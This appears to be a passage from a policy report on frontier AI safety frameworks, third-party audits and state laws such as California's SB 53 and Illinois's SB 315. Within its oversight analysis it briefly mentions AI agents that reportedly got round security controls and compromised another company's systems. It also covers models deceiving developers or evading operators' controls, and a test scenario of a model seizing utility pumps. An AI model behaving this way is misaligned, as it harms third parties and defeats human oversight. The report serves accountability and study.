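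Anthropic does best on accountability. It has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75 per cent for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it credit for committing to third-party audits, but one noted that its safety evaluations had not been independently audited.

### xAI's framework before and after June 2026

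In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) used xAI as an example of a company that complies with SB 53 without revealing much. Bullock called its framework "barebones" and argued that California has no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors. The article appeared in July but describes the law as about five months old, so it almost certainly refers to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December. xAI replaced that version with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective 30 June.

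| Item | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Malicious use and loss of control | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Threshold | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries; dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Mentions acceptance criteria and risk tiers but states none |
| Test | Names several public benchmarks, including virology questions and 40 hacking challenges | Lists types of test but names no benchmark |
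| Result | General conclusions, such as hacking ability below a human professional's | No scores or conclusions about a particular model |
| Decision | Weighs benefits against the risks that benchmarks reveal | Proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Residual risk | Partly covered by the limit on restricted queries | Considered, with a safety margin, but no figure |
| Person accountable | Unnamed "risk owners" | Unnamed "risk owners" |

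The empty cell for results in June is the least troubling, because frameworks often leave results to system cards. The missing thresholds are worse, because without them readers cannot tell whether xAI has kept its June promise not to proceed with a model unless it found the risks acceptable. That promise sounds stricter than weighing risks against benefits, but xAI didn't say what it considers acceptable.

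The June version is better in other ways. xAI covers more kinds of harm, promises a full assessment at least once a year, and describes the steps for estimating each risk. Much of the wording follows the EU's Code of Practice, which xAI cites. The account of risk assessment is orderly, but it seems to leave out the company's own choices.

The December limits were easy to check but lax. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. A model could be dishonest in 49 per cent of cases and still pass. The limit on restricted queries was stricter, but it applied to single questions. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 phrasings of a question would have a 51 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also didn't state how many queries the test contained. Dropping these limits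 probably reduced the public's protection only slightly, but it removed the two promises that an outsider could most easily have caught xAI breaking.

The June version also omits the December version's section on third-party review and its sentence about assessing risks before extensive internal use. California's SB 53 requires a framework to address both topics. xAI doesn't mention the law in the June document, so the company may cover these topics elsewhere. Bullock's judgement that xAI complied doesn't necessarily apply to the June version.

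### What the reviews measure

Three organisations have assessed many companies using a common set of questions. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42, an Emirati company in their sample, write its framework.

| Review | Evidence | Companies | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Policies published by December 2025 | 12 | Looks for nine common elements | Between 7 and 12 policies contain each element |
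| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks published by late 2025 | 12 | Scores 65 weighted criteria from 0 to 100 per cent | 8 to 34 per cent, median 18 |
| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 | 9 | Seven experts grade six areas, using 37 indicators | 0.33 to 2.66 on a scale up to 4.3 |

METR records whether an element is present, which is useful for spotting omissions. Of the twelve policies, only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve mentioned accountability, including xAI's. But Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16 per cent for governance, and the Future of Life Institute found that the company had no defined decision-maker. On a checklist, a vague sentence about responsibility can count the same as a description of a committee with the power to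 stop a release.

The scores from Stelling and colleagues show how much companies could improve by copying one another. They combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54 per cent, three times the median. On governance it scored 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20. Companies already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

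Even the imaginary framework scored only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. None of the companies had published probability and severity scores for its risk scenarios. Pressure to disclose could probably improve governance quickly, but companies cannot copy a method of estimating risk from one another, because none of them has one.

Small differences in rank mean little. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. They scored each criterion in steps, such as 25 or 50 per cent. If all 65 criteria had counted equally, raising three of them by one such step would have added about 1.2 points to a company's total. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers research, incidents and whistleblowing, ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta described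 its threat scenarios in more detail and Google DeepMind used language that left it more discretion.

The Future of Life Institute's overall scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind and 1.32 for Meta. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai scored below 1. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B minus and xAI a D. These grades depend heavily on individual judgement, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and not every expert graded every area. Evidence collection also ended before xAI rewrote its framework, so its D does not apply to the June version.

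### A good document and an unsafe model

Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a framework with a threshold for every risk and a named executive to enforce it, but sets the thresholds so high that a model would already be dangerous before it crossed one. Another company, Marlow, publishes two vague pages, but its staff test models thoroughly and delay any that worry them. Larkfield would score higher on its disclosures even though it would release the more dangerous model.

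Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Under their criteria, a company earns credit for having a threshold or hiring an auditor, even if the threshold is too lenient or the auditor incompetent. They also took each framework at face value, so a company could score well without following it. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and called this a significant limitation.

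Nor would the framework's score change if Larkfield trained a successor to Heron with ten times its ability to help an attacker.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework with a low score probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever the staff do in private. An investor or regulator can reasonably ask Marlow to write down the practices it relies on, because the people who follow them may leave. A high score means the framework contains specific promises that a reader can check.

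### Companies that rewrite their own promises

All twelve policies in METR's comparison allow for revision, which is reasonable because tests go out of date, models acquire unexpected abilities, and companies learn which safeguards work. Revisions are more troubling when they change what a company will do if it cannot make a model safe.

Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to pause on its own if necessary. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now promised only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors did. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

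The usual defence is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. The Frontier Model Forum made a similar case against a fixed baseline. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute observed that the three companies would stop only if several well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, did so at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the three defined what would trigger or end the pause.

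The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They feared a race to the bottom. Suppose two companies, Larkfield and Marlow, each promise to pause only if the other does. Both train models that cross their thresholds, and each sees the other carrying on, so neither stops and neither has broken its promise.

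The strength of the companies' defence depends on the danger. It may hold for misuse, where an attacker could use Marlow's model instead. But if the danger is that Heron will evade its operators' controls, Marlow's carelessness does not make Heron safer, and releasing both models exposes the public to two dangers instead of one. A competitor clause that covers every risk is therefore too broad.

One argument in Anthropic's favour is that a company misleads people if it promises to pause alone when it knows it won't. An honest weak promise is more useful to a legislator than a strong one that the company would drop under pressure, because the honest promise lets the legislator see that only a law binding every developer is likely to produce a pause.

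Readers can judge a revision by filling in the seven items for both versions and checking what happened between them. xAI's draft framework of early 2025 included capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August xAI published the final version, *Risk Management Framework* (2025), without the thresholds. xAI had never put the draft into effect, so it broke no promise, and the order of events doesn't prove why it dropped the thresholds. Still, removing a threshold after a model has crossed it deserves more suspicion than replacing it with a better test beforehand.

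Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons. SB 53 now requires companies to justify material changes. Anthropic welcomed the law because it meant that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly", though they can still do so openly. It is also unclear whether the requirement covers a policy that a company keeps outside its legal framework, as Anthropic does. In its June 2026 framework, xAI gives no reason for dropping the limits it had set in December.

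### Whether the law changed what companies publish

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, so it matters whether companies disclose more under the law than they did voluntarily. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had published a framework by September 2024, and METR counted twelve by December 2025, before SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Companies' promises in Seoul probably explain more of this growth than SB 53 does, though some companies may have been preparing for the law.

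The content of the frameworks gives mixed evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI's first framework under SB 53 described its scope in almost the same words as its voluntary one from August, with California's definition of catastrophic risk added. xAI rewrote the framework more extensively six months later, borrowing from the EU Code. Anthropic's legal framework was less comprehensive than its voluntary policy, as Coglianese and Lazer's model would predict when a regulator can punish a company for breaking its own plan.

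The record on system cards is no clearer. Nolan (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one. xAI now states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for all its frontier models, but Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that a new model had launched without one in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's grades don't establish whether companies have disclosed more. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D plus, OpenAI's fell from C plus to C, and xAI's fell from D to F. But the institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military work, and a new expert joined the panel, so a company could have disclosed more and still received a lower grade.

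A sound comparison would apply the same questions to each company's documents from before and after SB 53. The earlier documents should predate September 2025, when the law passed, because companies could start preparing for it after that. Scorers should not know which version they are reading. They should count specific, checkable statements separately from length, since a longer framework may contain fewer of them. They should also score system cards.

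The study would also need to compare these companies with ones the law does not cover. Suppose Larkfield's documents contained three of the seven items before the law and five afterwards, while the documents of Marlow, which is too small for the main duties to apply, went from three to four. Larkfield would probably have added one item without the law, so the best estimate of the law's effect is one item rather than two.

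SB 53's effect is hard to measure by comparing real companies. Few are large enough for its main duties to apply, and the smaller or foreign companies left for comparison differ from them in many other ways. Several are also subject to EU rules that arrived at about the same time. With so few companies, one rewritten framework could change the result.

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies on frameworks that mostly predate SB 53 and published the reasons for every score, so researchers could already apply the same 65 criteria to the current versions. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the Future of Life Institute cites, is an older baseline for openness about models in general, with editions from October 2023 and May 2024. Researchers should save each framework and system card on the day it appears, because a company may take down the old version when it posts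 the new one.

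## Verifying the disclosures and enforcing the rule

Larkfield's account of Heron could be clear and detailed but still false, and an outsider would have to see the records behind it to find out. Outsiders can check whether a company's statements are true, whether it followed its framework, and whether the framework is adequate. Only the last check requires them to decide how much risk is tolerable.

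### What an outsider can check

Larkfield reported that volunteers who used Heron scored an average of 11 points higher than those who used a search engine. An auditor can check this by recalculating the averages from the original scores. Larkfield also promised to test every new model with its safeguards off, and the auditor can read the logs to see whether staff did so. It is harder to judge whether Larkfield's framework is adequate. The framework requires further safeguards only if the difference exceeds 15 points, so the auditor must estimate how dangerous a 15-point difference is and then decide whether the public should accept that danger.

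Two auditors could therefore agree on the scores, the logs and the size of the danger and still reach opposite conclusions about the framework, just as two senators could mean different levels of risk by "adequate".

| What the auditor checks | Evidence needed | Depends on tolerable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Are the statements true? | Original test data and internal reports | No |
| Did the company follow its framework? | Logs, dates and records of decisions | No, if the promises are specific |
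| Is the framework adequate? | All of the above, plus an estimate of the harm | Yes |

A legislature that cannot agree on how much risk is tolerable can therefore still require outsiders to check whether a company's disclosures are true and whether it keeps its promises. But vague promises make it hard to check compliance without also judging the risk. If Larkfield promises to release Heron only if the risk is "acceptable", an auditor must either decide what is acceptable or merely confirm that a manager recorded the risk as acceptable.

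An outside reviewer can accept a company's conclusion about danger and still doubt how the company applied its own threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that covered, among other things, the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

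The same report shows how a statement can be accurate but incomplete. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty. An auditor looking only for false statements would have passed it, so the auditor's instructions should also cover misleading omissions.

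### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to make frontier developers hire outside auditors when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as adding audits to a set of rules that California and New York had begun. Most of SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's SB 53. The Illinois law's whistleblower duties start in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

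Each year, Larkfield would first choose an auditor. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Larkfield may not make the fee depend on the findings.

Larkfield would then open its records to the auditor, who may see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents that Larkfield published with redactions. Larkfield may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises and take no copies.

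The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether Larkfield has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material departure and the reasons for it, and assess Larkfield's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

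This audit checks whether a company's statements are true and whether it follows its framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. Larkfield could pass if it raised its threshold from 15 points to 90 and followed the new rule. The audit applies to the section of the act that requires a company to publish and follow a framework and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether Larkfield reported them.

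The state is also entitled only to the redacted report, even if the attorney general asks for a copy. The auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence, so officials would struggle to notice if the auditor was too lenient.

The duty to publish prevents an abuse seen under New York City's hiring law, where some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private. Larkfield could not lawfully withhold a finished report. But the audit section does not prohibit replacing an auditor before the report is finished, so Larkfield could dismiss one who asked awkward questions. Illinois could discourage this by requiring companies to report every change of auditor and the reason for it.

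### Certified verifiers in California

California started by regulating auditors rather than requiring audits. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, on independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, on auditors generally. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that it does not require any developer to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

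By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organizations. Applicants will submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The agency will consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they would assess. Designated organizations must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization, for example if it misrepresents its work or has a serious conflict of interest.

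AB 1405 covers a wider group. According to its official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for misconduct and refer the case to the attorney general.

Legislators weakened both bills before passing them. Under the July version of SB 813, one consideration was whether a verifier could confirm that an AI system kept risk at an "appropriate" level, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law refers only to assessing risks and choosing metrics and methods. An early version would have had courts presume that developers had taken reasonable care if a certifier had approved their model, according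 to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A court may now treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars this only while they are taking part in the audit.

California will designate organizations that could judge whether a framework is adequate, but it doesn't tell them how much risk to accept or require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. Neither law prevents Larkfield from hiring a California-designated organization for its Illinois audit.

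Business groups told the Assembly committee that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", without common procedures or professional rules. This is a reason to train and certify auditors before requiring audits, but auditors also need clients to gain experience. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even the voluntary scheme because it would create separate California standards while national and international ones were still being developed. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

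### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains. The six METR staff received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

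In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI said that each organisation would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that the company could redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Company's control |
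|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary to check compliance | Company publishes the auditor's report | May redact, but must describe redactions as far as secrecy allows |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes | May require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Each assessor publishes | May redact and request delays |

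METR's work at Anthropic shows the benefits and limits of greater access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under earlier terms, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing.

METR saw far more with its new access, but Anthropic also redacted far more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence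 it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore learned what METR had concluded but could not check most of the reasoning. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor might have read it differently. Outsiders also cannot repeat an analysis without seeing the data. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

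A company could let a second assessor examine the same confidential evidence and publish whether it agreed with the first. OpenAI's four assessors could do this if their scopes overlapped. Readers still would not see the evidence, but they would learn whether the conclusion depended on the assessor.

These arrangements are also voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have pledged to the White House that they will work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that pledge and still replace an assessor whose conclusions it disliked.

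### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

An Illinois auditor's fee doesn't depend on its findings, but a critical report could lose it next year's contract. Bullock predicts a "race to the bottom" in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He considers the audit provisions well designed but thinks Illinois lacks the capacity to run a complex auditing programme. The act also gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed rules.

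Invented figures show how strong the incentive to be lenient could be. An auditor earns $2 million a year from Larkfield and hopes to keep the contract for five more years, so it has $10 million at stake. A harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 60 per cent, which costs the auditor $5 million on average. A lenient report carries a 5 per cent chance that the state will find out and withdraw a licence worth $20 million, which costs the auditor $1 million on average. The two costs would be equal only if the state caught a quarter of lenient reports.

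In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed several ways to prevent what it called "evaluator shopping". Governments could license evaluators and require them to certify that they are independent of AI developers. An agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they reason in public, then randomly assign highly rated ones to companies, particularly in high-stakes cases. The government or a shared industry fund could pay the evaluators. Evaluators might also have to wait before taking a job with a developer.

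A lenient auditor can lose its license, but in the example that risk isn't enough to deter leniency. Random assignment works better because Larkfield no longer decides whether to rehire the auditor, so the auditor doesn't lose business by writing a harsh report. But it requires a large enough pool of qualified evaluators, which does not yet exist. A new team each year would also have to learn Larkfield's systems from scratch, and might miss things that a team with years of experience there would notice. A legislature could assign auditors at random for fixed three-year terms, to keep some of that experience without letting the company choose.

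Pooled funding stops Larkfield from threatening to withhold an auditor's fee. But if Larkfield can still choose who receives the money, an auditor has a reason to please it, so pooled funding needs to be paired with random assignment of auditors. The companies paying into the fund might also press for a smaller budget if they disliked the audits in general.

Anthropic's support for these rules is notable because it would be subject to them, but Anthropic itself chose METR. It also suggested that a government agency might eventually carry out evaluations. That would remove the commercial incentive to be lenient, but the agency would need to hire people with the necessary skills.

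### Penalties for false statements

Audits have little force if a company can ignore their findings. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York has the same limits.

Illinois bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and also bars large ones from misdescribing how they follow their frameworks. Like California, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when the science is uncertain. But it could also protect a manager who never asked the safety team for bad news, unless a court found it unreasonable not to ask.

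Anthropic's proposal would deal with this by requiring each developer to certify annually that it had followed its framework, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Someone at Larkfield would then have to check before signing. Anthropic also suggested that penalties rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. If the maximum were 1 per cent of revenue, a developer earning $20 billion a year could pay $200 million, compared with $1 million in California.

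Delaying a company's releases could deter it more than either amount. Anthropic listed the option of letting an agency stop a company from releasing further models until it had completed a missing evaluation or replaced an unqualified evaluator. The agency might have to ask a court for the order, to prevent abuse. An Illinois law will bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement starting in 2027, but that statement records facts such as a company's identity and owners, so it isn't a check on safety.

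### Why punishing broken promises can reward vague ones

Larkfield and Marlow have written different frameworks for the test in which a model tries to seize a water utility's pumps. Larkfield's is strict:

> Before release, we will make 300 attempts with safeguards switched off. We will not release the model if the 95 per cent upper bound on its success rate is 1 per cent or more.

Marlow's is vague:

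> We will conduct appropriate testing before release and apply safeguards where warranted.

Larkfield's staff make 290 attempts before a computer fault ends the test, and the company releases the model on schedule. None of the attempts succeeded, so the upper bound on the success rate is 1.03 per cent. Marlow makes 60 attempts, also without success, which gives an upper bound of 4.9 per cent. Larkfield has much better evidence that its model is safe, but it has broken its framework and Marlow probably hasn't.

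The difference grows with the number of promises. If Larkfield makes 20 specific promises and Marlow makes three, and each promise has a 5 per cent chance of being broken in a year, Larkfield would break an average of one a year and Marlow 0.15. If auditors catch 80 per cent of broken promises and the regulator fines the company $1 million for each one caught, Larkfield would pay an average of $800,000 a year and Marlow $120,000. Larkfield would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one fine in a given year, compared with about 12 per cent for Marlow.

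Better auditing gives companies a stronger reason to keep their disclosures vague. If auditors caught 20 per cent of lapses, Larkfield would expect to pay $170,000 a year more than Marlow. At 80 per cent, the difference is $680,000. Larkfield's lawyers would sensibly advise it to replace "300 attempts" with "appropriate testing". The public would then have a weaker promise about testing, and the next year's auditor would find fewer violations.

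A legislature can reduce this problem by punishing companies more for hiding a lapse than for the lapse itself. If Larkfield promptly reported that it had stopped at 290 attempts and explained why, it could escape a fine for a minor lapse, but it would face the full penalty for a false statement if it claimed to have completed all 300. Illinois's auditors can already make a similar distinction in their reports, because they judge whether a company "substantially" complied and record its reasons for departing from the rules. This approach protects careful companies that make specific promises, but making Marlow's framework more specific requires the law to set some minimum content.

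### The allegation against OpenAI

An early dispute over SB 53 was about what an unclear promise required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as having "high" cybersecurity capability, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards in case a model at that level misbehaved, for example by deceiving its developers.

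OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported that month. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant these protections to apply only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it believed this model could not. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Both sides could accept every fact about the model's cybersecurity tests and still disagree about whether OpenAI had followed its framework. An auditor could have asked for pre-release records showing how staff understood the sentence. If staff had always read it the way OpenAI later did, the company's explanation would be more convincing than if that reading had first appeared when the model was ready.

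A legislature could also tell courts to settle such disputes against whoever wrote the unclear sentence, as they often do with contracts. That would give companies a reason to write clearly, because a court might read Marlow's vague promise of "appropriate testing" to mean the testing that other leading developers carried out.

### Employees and evaluators

Auditors depend on the records they receive, so employees may be the only people who know that something is missing. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the state's act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. But the act defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, much as California does. If a Larkfield software engineer with no safety duties discovered that someone had altered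 Heron's test logs, the engineer might not be covered.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Anthropic's June proposal would let contractors as well as employees use a company's anonymous reporting channels, and would ban contracts that restrict people from reporting to the authorities. AB 1405 protects some whistleblowers who work for registered auditors.

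Protection should also cover employees who warn of dangers that break no law. Bullock criticises a draft federal bill for protecting only employees who report violations of federal law, because lawful AI development could still endanger the public. For example, an employee might discover that Heron had an alarming ability that Larkfield's framework didn't mention. California already protects the safety staff it covers when they report such dangers.

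SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities, but it does not name outside evaluators such as METR as protected recipients. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information.

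The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

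The public accounts don't establish who was right. A company has good reason to control information that could help thieves or competitors, but staff who fear dismissal may tell an evaluator only what their managers have approved. A written agreement could reduce the conflict by listing what employees may share with an evaluator without asking permission and protecting anyone who follows the list in good faith. A legislature could also add approved evaluators to the people employees may lawfully warn, provided the evaluators keep sensitive details confidential.

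## Adding minimum standards to a disclosure rule

A legislature that finds companies' disclosures too thin can strengthen the rule without prescribing how companies test their models. It can set a minimum quality for the documents, list the risks they must cover, have outsiders judge whether the safeguards are adequate, or let an agency block a dangerous model. Larkfield could still design its own pathogen test under any of these options. But officials would need to know more than SB 53 requires them to, and most of the options require someone in government to decide how much risk is tolerable.

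| Step | What the regulator newly needs to know | What it newly decides about tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality for documents | What a useful account of a test contains | Nothing |
| Required risk categories | Which dangers are plausible enough to assess | Which harms count |
| Outside judgement of adequacy | Who is competent to judge, and how to check their work | The acceptance criterion, unless it leaves that to the outsider |
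| Power to block a model | How dangerous one particular model is, often at short notice | Whether that model's risk justifies the cost of stopping it |
| Prescribed test | Which test works on every developer's models, and when it goes out of date | The pass mark |

A legislature can take these steps in another order or skip some. For example, a state could let an agency shut down a model in an emergency without ever setting a standard for system cards.

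### Minimum quality for documents

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its disclosure duties closely follow SB 53, but it would also let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks and system cards. Bullock considers this power one of the draft's main improvements on the state laws.

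With that power, Commerce could reject Larkfield's disclosure about Heron because it gave no scores and no threshold. Officials would need to know which details make a test report informative, such as the number of volunteers and whether the safeguards were on. That is much easier than knowing which biological test is best, and they would not have to decide whether a difference of 15 points is too dangerous.

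Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, also published in June 2026, would set the minimum contents of a company's safety framework in law. The safety framework would have to identify the models it covers, describe the standards, tests and safeguards for each required risk, and name the officer accountable for it. Anthropic would also require a risk report at least every six months, covering the models a developer sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. Under SB 53, Larkfield could use Heron internally from January to October without publishing anything about it, but Anthropic's proposal would require a report on Heron by the summer if it was substantially riskier than Larkfield's public models.

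Anthropic also proposed that readers should be able to follow most of the reasoning in these reports from public information, and to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone who had seen everything. This standard is demanding, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic itself redacted in October.

If a statute lists what companies must disclose, the requirements are harder for a reluctant agency to weaken but slower to update. Letting an agency set "minimum quality" is more flexible but less predictable. If Commerce used that power to require system cards to report the result of a particular test, it would turn a disclosure rule into a method rule without a vote in Congress. Drafters who want to prevent this could add a sentence that lets the agency regulate only how companies report their tests.

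### Required risk categories

Anthropic would require every covered developer to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear harm, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal included.

Automated research is the hardest of the four to justify to a sceptic, because it doesn't hurt anyone directly. It matters only if models improve faster than companies can make them safe. Someone who shares LeCun's estimate of the danger might see it only as faster progress. Putting it on the list therefore requires a judgement about which risks count, but the burden on the developer is fairly small, since it only has to assess the danger and report what it finds.

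Definitions can widen the categories too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act draft leaves out the state laws' condition that the deaths or damage come from a single incident. Suppose a gang used Heron in five separate attacks, each killing 15 people. No single attack would meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the total of 75 could count under the federal draft.

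California's rules on incidents have a more urgent gap. A lawyer told Newsweek that during 2026 hundreds of AI agents coordinated with one another, got round security controls and compromised another company's systems (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). The agents were OpenAI's, and the company was Hugging Face. SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

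Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would make incidents of this kind reportable within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, as a catastrophic risk. Its threshold would be 10^25 training operations, a tenth of SB 53's. It defines large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so a well-funded start-up with no revenue would no longer escape the main duties.

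### Outside judgement of adequacy

The draft Great American AI Act would require each large developer to hire a licensed independent verification organization within a year of passage and every six months after that. The verifier would check that the developer had complied, as an Illinois auditor will. It would also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks" (draft quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

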